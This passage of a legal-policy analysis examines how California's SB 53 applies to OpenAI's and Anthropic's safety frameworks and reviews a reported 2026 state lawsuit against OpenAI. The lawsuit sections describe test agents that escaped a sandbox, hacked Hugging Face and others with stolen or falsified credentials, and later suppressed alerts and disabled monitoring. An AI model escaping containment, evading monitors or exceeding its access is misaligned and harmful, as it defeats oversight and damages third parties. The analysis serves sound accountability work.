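| Cyber offence | High for GPT-5.6, which nearly matches Tier 2. Critical for Astra, which nearly matches Tier 3 | Little more than a label |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High for GPT-5.6 in biology and chemistry, which nearly matches Tier 2 | Little for biology and chemistry |
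| Harmful manipulation | None | Nothing yet, because the framework does not define any tiers for it |
| Loss of control | A rating for AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the category | A judgment on how autonomous the model is and whether it can evade monitoring |

The complaint is therefore much stronger on loss of control than on the other three categories. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many methods of detection. A self-improvement rating is not enough to determine whether Astra had reached that tier.

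### What the new framework promises

Forlini reported that OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model a tier in each category and to applying different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company wrote that it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory", except those related to self-improvement. It promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't tie specific ones to any tier.

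Other sentences are firmer. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It said that it also publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches.

OpenAI can therefore plausibly argue that it never promised to publish a tier number. It would have a harder time arguing that it never promised to assess loss of control or to publish any details of the assessment. It might point to its work on self-improvement, which the framework counts as a source of loss-of-control risk, or to deception tests reported elsewhere in a system card. Whether these are enough depends on how a court interprets "details", and it could reasonably find that a few relevant results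 qualify.

### Silence, a missing document or a broken promise

A system card that omits loss of control makes no false statement about it, so the attorney general would have to find a sentence that the omission makes misleading. For example, if OpenAI had written that it "assessed Astra under our Frontier Governance Framework", readers would assume that the assessment covered all four categories. The reported complaint does not identify such a sentence, and OpenAI clearly labelled the ratings it published as Preparedness Framework ratings.

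The new framework is also a public statement, however, and much of it is in the present tense. If OpenAI was not estimating loss-of-control risk at all, its claim that it "currently" did so was false. The ban covers this subject because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, as a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows. OpenAI could argue in good faith that in May it expected to have the process running by the next release, though that argument would be weaker by the third release. This false-statement theory is the best available for the September complaint, but it requires proof that OpenAI did no such assessment, and that proof would already establish a breach of the framework.

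The type of violation depends on whether OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control risk internally. If staff had put Astra in a loss-of-control tier and the company left this out of its transparency report, which must summarise such assessments, the attorney general could seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. If nobody made such an assessment, there was nothing to summarise, and the violation would be a failure to comply with the framework. To avoid both charges, OpenAI would probably have to argue that a loss-of-control assessment was not "appropriate and practicable" for these models, which would be awkward after the July incident.

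In its new framework, OpenAI calls its "Safety and Security Model Report" the equivalent of SB 53's transparency report and separately says it "also" publishes details in system cards. If the model report is not public, OpenAI would need to rely on the system card as its transparency report, and the card would have to contain everything the law requires.

If OpenAI published a loss-of-control tier for Astra in October, the September report would still have been incomplete on the day it was due. A prompt correction might persuade the attorney general not to sue or a judge to set a smaller penalty. OpenAI also could not rely on having sent the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. That filing would prove that the assessment existed, making its absence from the system card harder to defend.

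The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation. Gallagher put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion.

### The framework that binds OpenAI now

Which document counts as OpenAI's SB 53 framework may matter more in future cases than either complaint. The Preparedness Framework contains the clause disputed in February. Its 2025 version also contains a much stricter promise to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The new framework has no equivalent of either. If it alone is the SB 53 framework, OpenAI could break both promises without breaching its duty to comply.

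The attorney general could argue that the label is not decisive, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it announced the new framework as applying relevant parts of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations. OpenAI would answer that it wrote the Preparedness Framework for a different purpose. That document covers harm on a far larger scale, such as thousands of deaths, and OpenAI expressly reserved the right to use different definitions in it. OpenAI probably has the better argument, because the statute leaves writing and publishing the framework to the developer, and OpenAI has now clearly identified one.

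The false-statement ban covers claims about managing catastrophic risk no matter which document is the company's legal framework, so the state could still penalise OpenAI for falsely stating that it had followed the Preparedness Framework. The ban may be the only part of SB 53 that applies to promises a company makes in a voluntary document rather than in its legal framework.

### The records that would decide each complaint

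For the February complaint, the most useful records would be drafts of the 2025 table and any comments on them. If an early draft made the misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy and an editor cut that condition to save space, OpenAI's account of its intentions would be credible. OpenAI would then have a strong good-faith defence to a false-statement claim, though it might still lose on the duty to comply because readers never saw the draft. Evidence that the safety team had started a misalignment safeguards report for the model would weaken that account, especially if the work stopped close to the launch date.

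Some of these records should exist because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to documenting the reports made to the Safety Advisory Group, and the group's decisions and reasoning. The framework also lets employees request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations, so people outside the group may know what it decided. If the group considered the misalignment clause before the launch and gave reasons for approving OpenAI's reading, the company would look careful. If the group never discussed the clause, OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were not required would look as if the company had worked it out afterwards.

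For the September complaint, the attorney general should first ask for the document in which OpenAI justified accepting Astra's risks, which the new framework requires for each model it covers. If that document includes a loss-of-control tier, that would suggest a case about the incomplete system card. If it doesn't mention loss of control, the case would be about the duty to comply. OpenAI's strongest evidence would be a record, made before the release, of why its staff thought the exploratory tiers were not yet practicable to apply.

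## Changing the framework: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Critics accused OpenAI of breaking promises that were still in its published frameworks. A developer can avoid that accusation by changing the promise first, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow at any time. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. Its 2026 rewrite of the policy shows how much a company can remove in one revision.

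### The right to revise

California requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. According to Morrison Foerster, New York has the same rule. No official has to approve the change, and neither law sets a standard for the justification. A truthful statement that the developer removed a test because it was delaying launches would satisfy both laws.

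Neither law defines a material modification. Deleting a promised test surely counts and correcting a spelling mistake does not, but other changes are less clear, such as rewording a threshold so that fewer models will cross it, which a company might call a clarification. The developer first decides whether such a change is material. If a court later disagrees, the developer faces a penalty for failing to publish a required document.

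One of the ten subjects a framework must cover is how the developer revisits and updates it. This gives the state a little more control, because the developer must comply with its framework, including the amendment procedure it describes. A company that promises to get its board's approval for every change, or to publish changes before they take effect, breaks the law if it fails to do so. A company can avoid such obligations by writing only "we will update this document from time to time."

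### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) tied to capability thresholds. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them or an equivalent, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

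Anthropic had also taken on the burden of proof. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), the company writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

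| Subject | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if all rivals at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic does not match them | Mostly dropped |
| Helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better | Kept |
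| Theft of model weights by hostile states | Protection required for any model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Protection recommended for the whole industry | Softened |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A single, higher threshold, with a "strong argument" for safety recommended for the industry | Softened |
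| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered by the thresholds | No threshold | Dropped |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | No threshold | Dropped |
| Overall risk | Summaries of reports on individual models | A public Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models | Added |
| Future safety work | General plans | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are "not hard commitments" | Added |

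Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacted a Risk Report, but allowed it to show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular security clearance. It also specified that the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses the threshold for automated AI research does not include cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress dry up, so that overall progress does not accelerate. If the law enforced the framework, this clarification would probably be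 a material modification, because several of the policy's remaining duties begin only at this threshold.

Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of the policy on its website, with a marked-up comparison for each of the first three updates after version 3.0 but none for version 3.0 itself. The change log describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a blog post. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would not have helped much, but the largest change therefore has the least specific entry in the log.

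### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

In that post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report's assessment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

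The argument behind these is about competition. If a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put it more bluntly to *Time*, opposing unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

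The third reason justifies not promising the impossible, but it does less to justify removing the general promise to pause, since Anthropic reported that it had met ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the best defence of that removal. They point out that because reaching a threshold had burdensome consequences, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it will not keep.

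They still object that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn far more public attention than a report that admits high risk and explains why the company is going ahead. They also fear that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding the new reports. Chris Painter of METR raised a related concern in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He liked the public reports and roadmaps, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits accepts a little more risk each time.

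Williams and Freund add that a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done some of this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked draft bill from the company would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

Anthropic has still paused work since dropping its promise to do so. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development. This is a larger step than the old policy ever led to, but Anthropic can end the pause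 at any time and for any reason. Under a framework with the force of law, a company that ended a promised pause early would be in breach.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The old promise always had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

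OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

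Such a clause would make a framework much harder to enforce. A developer that used it properly would still be complying with its framework. It might not even be modifying the framework, in which case the 30-day rule would not apply and the public might hear nothing. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need evidence about the rival's safeguards, which the developer under investigation may not have either. OpenAI's clause is easier to enforce because a missing public acknowledgement is simple to prove. Under Anthropic's footnote, a prediction that a rival was about to cross a threshold could be enough to invoke it.

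Unlike the earlier policy, Anthropic's current policy starts with the safeguards the company can manage alone and adds to them if its rivals' measures are strong or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay a release while it does so. An attorney general could do little to enforce these promises, since Anthropic decides whether it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" about its rivals.

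### Would SB 53 have prevented the rewriting?

The RSP is not Anthropic's SB 53 framework, so the law did not apply to the rewriting as a reader might expect. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and announced that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". A footnote in version 3.4 repeats this distinction. However, the February post refers to "public documentation including" the compliance framework, and according to the policy itself, it may serve some regulatory requirements. An attorney general could cite this wording to argue that the RSP is part of the legal framework. As with OpenAI's two documents, the company probably has the better argument.

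The separation is awkward given Anthropic's earlier support for the law. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic praised the bill for making developers accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, and cited its own RSP as an example. Yet the duty to comply probably does not apply to the RSP.

But the law would have allowed Anthropic to rewrite the RSP even if the RSP had been its legal framework. Anthropic published and explained the new text on the day it took effect, which is faster than the law requires. When it announced its compliance framework, the company wrote that under SB 53 safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", which is accurate, but the law still allows a company to abandon them openly.

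### When liability attaches

Suppose the developer in the earlier example drops its promise to run the biological weapons test on every new model. It adopts the new version of its framework on March 20 and publishes it on April 19, the thirtieth day. The consequences of releasing a model without the test depend on the release date.

| Release without the test | Version adopted inside the company | Version on the website | Duty to comply | False-statement ban |
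|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Old | Old | Breach | Breach if the company claims to have followed its framework |
| April 1 | New | Old | Unclear | Probable breach if it makes that claim without mentioning the change |
| May 1 | New | New | No breach | No breach, if the published justification is true |

The March release violates the framework, and deleting the promise three weeks later does not undo the violation. If the company argued that "its own frontier AI framework" means the version in force when the state sues, a court would be unlikely to accept this, because any developer could then erase a violation by editing its framework.

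Anthropic was in roughly this position before any of the laws existed. When it revised the RSP in October 2024, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of the previous version. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the new version extended to six months. It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin, which the new version replaced with a general requirement. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk. Under SB 53, a late test would still be a failure to comply even if the company later extended the deadline, and the company's own list would be the state's best evidence.

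The April release is the hardest case. The company would argue that the new version was already its framework, because the law gives a developer 30 days to publish a change after making it. The attorney general would reply that the law requires a developer to comply with a *published* framework, and that the company's reading would let it drop a test the day before every release. The company's reading fits the wording of the 30-day rule slightly better, while the attorney general's fits the purpose of the law.

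The false-statement ban is more useful to the state here. If the April system card contains "We followed our framework", the company knows that readers will compare the sentence with the only framework they can see, in which it promised to run the test. It could hardly call the sentence reasonable when one more clause would have made it accurate. The same investigation should establish when the company adopted the change, because a developer that had forgotten the test would be tempted to claim that it had already dropped the requirement. Board minutes and the document's editing history would show whether the change came before the missed test.

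A company can delete the promise without breaking it if it publishes the change before the May release. There is a precedent for this too. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for each safety level before it developed models that needed the level below. It removed that promise in March 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards two months later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's version history page did not highlight the change. The page mentions a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds at each upgrade, while in the policy's own change log Anthropic explains that it dropped the old promise as an unnecessary complication. That explanation would probably have been enough justification under SB 53.

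The same thing can happen with a promise the company does not yet have to keep. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. If the old policy had been a legal framework, the attorney general could still have asked whether Anthropic had made the showing it promised for Opus 4.6, but not for any later model.

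### Does liability reward vague promises?

A company's lawyers could conclude that a vague framework is safest, because every exact promise is one the company could break and the duty to comply has no good-faith exception. They might also object to publishing a list of lapses like Anthropic's in 2024 if each item could cost $1 million. On this view, the law punishes the most candid companies and encourages the others to disclose less.

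The evidence supports this only in part. Anthropic replaced its precise testing rules with looser ones more than a year before SB 53 took effect, so legal liability cannot have been the main cause. Anthropic also did not mention liability among its reasons for the 2026 rewrite, and the penalties are small compared with the commercial pressure.

The law's effect is easier to see in the separate compliance documents. Anthropic published one just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its own in May 2026. Each company kept its older policy outside the document it identified as its legal framework. Anthropic says it wants the RSP to describe best practice even where this differs from the law, and to stay focused on the worst risks. That may well be true, but the arrangement also lets Anthropic miss a target in the RSP without risking a penalty for non-compliance.

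One reply to the objection is that the law makes disclosure compulsory. This works fairly well for keeping the range of subjects broad. The voluntary RSP now has no threshold for nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, but Anthropic's legally required compliance framework covers both. Compulsory disclosure works much less well for keeping commitments strict. The transparency report must summarise the assessments that the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework, so a developer that promises fewer assessments has fewer to report.

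Another reply is that the justification for a change must be true, because it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer deletes its biological test and explains that the test "no longer gives useful information". If its own scientists had reported an alarming result from that test the week before, the explanation would be false and the company could not plausibly claim good faith. An Engadget headline said Anthropic rewrote its policy "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". Anthropic's published reasons do not mention that campaign, but the headline shows only that one event followed the other. If a developer did change its framework to please a customer and published only its other reasons, the justification could be a half-truth of the kind that cost Ethicon so much.

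This reply is limited because a company can give a bad reason truthfully, or give one too general to be false, such as "we have updated our approach in light of experience". The attorney general could argue that such a sentence is not a justification. The state would have a better case if a company explained one change but not another. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain why it removed nuclear and radiological risks. In an SB 53 framework, that omission would leave a gap in a required document.

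The last reply is that weakening a framework in public damages a company's reputation. Anthropic did lose some trust by rewriting its policy, and scrutiny had some effect. Readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0, and the company clarified two passages within six weeks, but it did not restore the promise to pause. Comparing the versions also depended on Anthropic keeping old ones online. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to do this or to mark its changes, so a less open company could replace its framework and leave critics to find an archived copy.

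Public roadmaps may be a partial answer, because they let a company be specific without promising a result. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it completed a goal for automated testing of its safeguards in October 2026, nearly three months early. Missing the goal would not have broken a commitment. But the claim to have completed it is a factual statement about managing catastrophic risk, so the false-statement ban applies if it is untrue. Anthropic's next such goal is a policy framework on how fast AI research should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

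### How much detail?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the writers, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The report describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that government bodies can check. That purpose implies that a framework should at least be specific enough for an outsider with access to the company's records to tell whether the company followed it. A promise of "appropriate" testing is too vague for that.

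A framework that named every test would need a published change and a justification every few months, because testing methods go out of date quickly. Anthropic gave this as a reason for moving away from fixed tests in 2024. Detail is more valuable in the parts of the framework that govern decisions, such as who must approve a release, what finding would stop it, and what the company will do if its safeguards are not ready. These parts need not change with each model, and the transparency report can describe the tests.

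California has not given any agency the power to demand this. Bills in New York and Congress would set minimum standards for frameworks. Under the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. Until such a bill passes, New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" is the strongest tool against a vague framework.

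## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading it about how safely the company tested its models. The lawsuit arose from an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, but Bonta cited the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that harm or endanger a community.

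### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It made the incident public on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

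*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several other incidents from the state's complaint that came to light later. The agents' targets included RubyGems (a repository of reusable software), the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

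### SB 53's reporting threshold

The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers have to report only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
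- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

The Hugging Face attack was plainly a loss of control, but nobody has reported a death or injury from it. The fourth item is the only one that might have applied. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw does not obviously deceive the developer. The state's reading is therefore reasonable.

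Boone reports that OpenAI later announced, in early October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes much closer to the fourth item, because the agents were in ordinary use and had interfered with the monitoring itself. The state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests.

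Senator Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law, and he is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An incident could qualify if a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, which describes the Hugging Face attack well.

The state's view of the threshold did not rule out an SB 53 case on other grounds, such as a breach of OpenAI's framework or a false statement about catastrophic risk.

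### The investigation and the dispute over documents

Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes him as saying he had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not mention SB 53.

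In 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI had to negotiate those commitments with the state, but it writes its SB 53 framework alone and can change it at any time.

Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California's Government Code lets the head of a state department demand documents, testimony and written answers before filing a lawsuit. The attorney general does not first need evidence that a company broke the law. Under *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), it is enough that the department has authority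 to investigate the subject, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. If the company refuses, the attorney general must ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that disobeys the order can be held in contempt of court.

The attorney general can use this power to demand the unredacted frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to keep, but not to obtain test results that nobody kept.

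The state and OpenAI disagree about how the company responded. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office to share information.

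Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can meet investigators often and give them few documents. The most striking number in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But messages to outsiders include only what the company chose to tell them. To prove that OpenAI missed warnings in the weeks before the attack, the state needs the alerts, the logs of what the agents did, and the staff's messages about both.

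OpenAI might defend some redactions. It could withhold legal advice, and it had good reason to be careful with details of unrepaired flaws in other organisations' systems. Withholding business secrets from the state is harder to justify, because a state officer who discloses a company's confidential information obtained in such an investigation generally commits a misdemeanour.

The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the records. The state can now demand documents from OpenAI and question witnesses under oath, though OpenAI can do the same to the state. A judge can punish a party that refuses, in serious cases by treating disputed facts as proven. OpenAI must also preserve relevant records, even if SB 53 would not have required it to create or keep them. Suing may have been quicker than fighting over the subpoenas.

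### The assurances that the state calls misleading

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm, in San Francisco Superior Court. He made his allegations "on information and belief", which means the state believes them but does not claim direct knowledge. His main deception claim is that OpenAI reassured customers and the public about its safeguards when it had reason to know they were inadequate.

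| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. Agents inside the company could later suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
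| OpenAI's sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | Hundreds of agents broke out in July, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| OpenAI applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting, pressed on despite evidence that its defences were too weak, and did not follow its own internal policies |

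The claim about oversight looks the strongest. "Constant oversight" describes something a company either does or does not do, and by its own account, OpenAI did not notice a two-and-a-half-day attack until the victim told it. The company could answer that it was recording everything the agents did but had not yet reviewed the records. That might be true, but few readers would understand "constant oversight" to mean that.

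The claim about sandboxes is partly a prediction, and a well-designed sandbox can still fail. The significance of the 80 losses of control depends partly on how many tests OpenAI ran, because 80 in 500 would be far worse than 80 in 5 million. It also depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page is very different from one that steals passwords. When OpenAI learned of the incidents matters most. If it knew of 40 escapes when it described its sandboxes as secure, the state has a very good case. If it found nearly all of the 80 in a search of old records after July, the statement may still have been likely to deceive, but it would be much harder to call it a deliberate lie.

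The state also needs OpenAI's exact words, but Bonta paraphrases the assurances in the introduction to the complaint. "We test in secure environments" is easier to prove false than "we work hard to contain our models", and a judge might dismiss the second as puffery, like the general praise for SolarWinds' security.

The allegation about removed safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because developers have a good reason to test models without their usual protections. If a model refuses to help with hacking, testing won't show how well it can hack. But a company that removes the protections inside a model needs stronger protections around it, and the state accuses OpenAI of lacking those too.

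Breaking an unpublished policy does not in itself violate SB 53, but the internal policies cited in the allegation can serve as evidence of deception under the UCL. If OpenAI told the public it had strong safeguards while its staff ignored the rules that created them, the statement was misleading even if it never mentioned those rules.

The state's second theory of deception is more unusual. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises the complaint, Bonta also treats the agents' own behaviour as fraudulent, because they entered other organisations' systems through impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials. The state need not prove that a model meant to deceive anyone, but it must usually show that the practice was likely to deceive members of the public, and a false login may deceive only a computer. OpenAI could reasonably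 argue that this is hacking rather than fraud.

### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

The first point has some factual support. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of nonprofits sues five developers over such incidents. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But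 a company cannot defend a misleading statement by showing that its rivals have the same problem. The argument helps more against the claim that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable, since a court may consider what other careful companies do.

OpenAI's safety improvements may help it persuade a judge that the state no longer needs a court order. In August, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the company announced more isolated sandboxes, less internet access for models under test, tighter control of model weights, and more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning. The state should not be able to use these measures to prove that OpenAI was at fault, because California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an event for that purpose. It could still use them to show that safer testing was possible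 if OpenAI denied it.

OpenAI also wrote in August that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. The state will probably quote that sentence often. It doesn't prove that OpenAI knew this before July, but Bonta says the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he argues from those warnings that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

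### Does the complaint rely on SB 53?

The UCL covers unlawful business practices, so Bonta could have pleaded a breach of SB 53 as unfair competition, even though the complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute.

California's attorney general does not seem to have pleaded an SB 53 violation through the "unlawful" part of the UCL. Vinyas's summary lists three kinds of UCL violation: creating a public nuisance, committing fraudulent and deceptive acts, and committing unfair acts such as developing very capable models without safeguards that match the risk. It does not include an SB 53 violation or a breach of the 2025 restructuring agreement. Boone, Johnson, Stanciuc and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, do not mention an SB 53 claim either. This is good evidence but not proof, because a summary or a news story could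 leave out a statute that takes up one paragraph of a long complaint.

The state can also change its claims, since California courts readily allow plaintiffs to amend a complaint early in a case. It might do so if OpenAI's records show that the company broke its published framework.

### How the laws compare

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | Any | Any |
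| What the state must prove | One of four failures, such as a material falsehood about catastrophic risk or a breach of the developer's framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. For fraud, a statement or practice likely to deceive | A substantial and unreasonable interference with health, comfort or property that affects a considerable number of people |
| Main defences | The good-faith exception (for false statements only), the framework's wording, and the limits of the definitions | The statement was true, puffery or an honest opinion, or another law permits the conduct | Too few people are affected, the danger is speculative, or the defendant did not cause it |
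| Court orders | None | Injunction, restitution | Order to end the nuisance |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | None |

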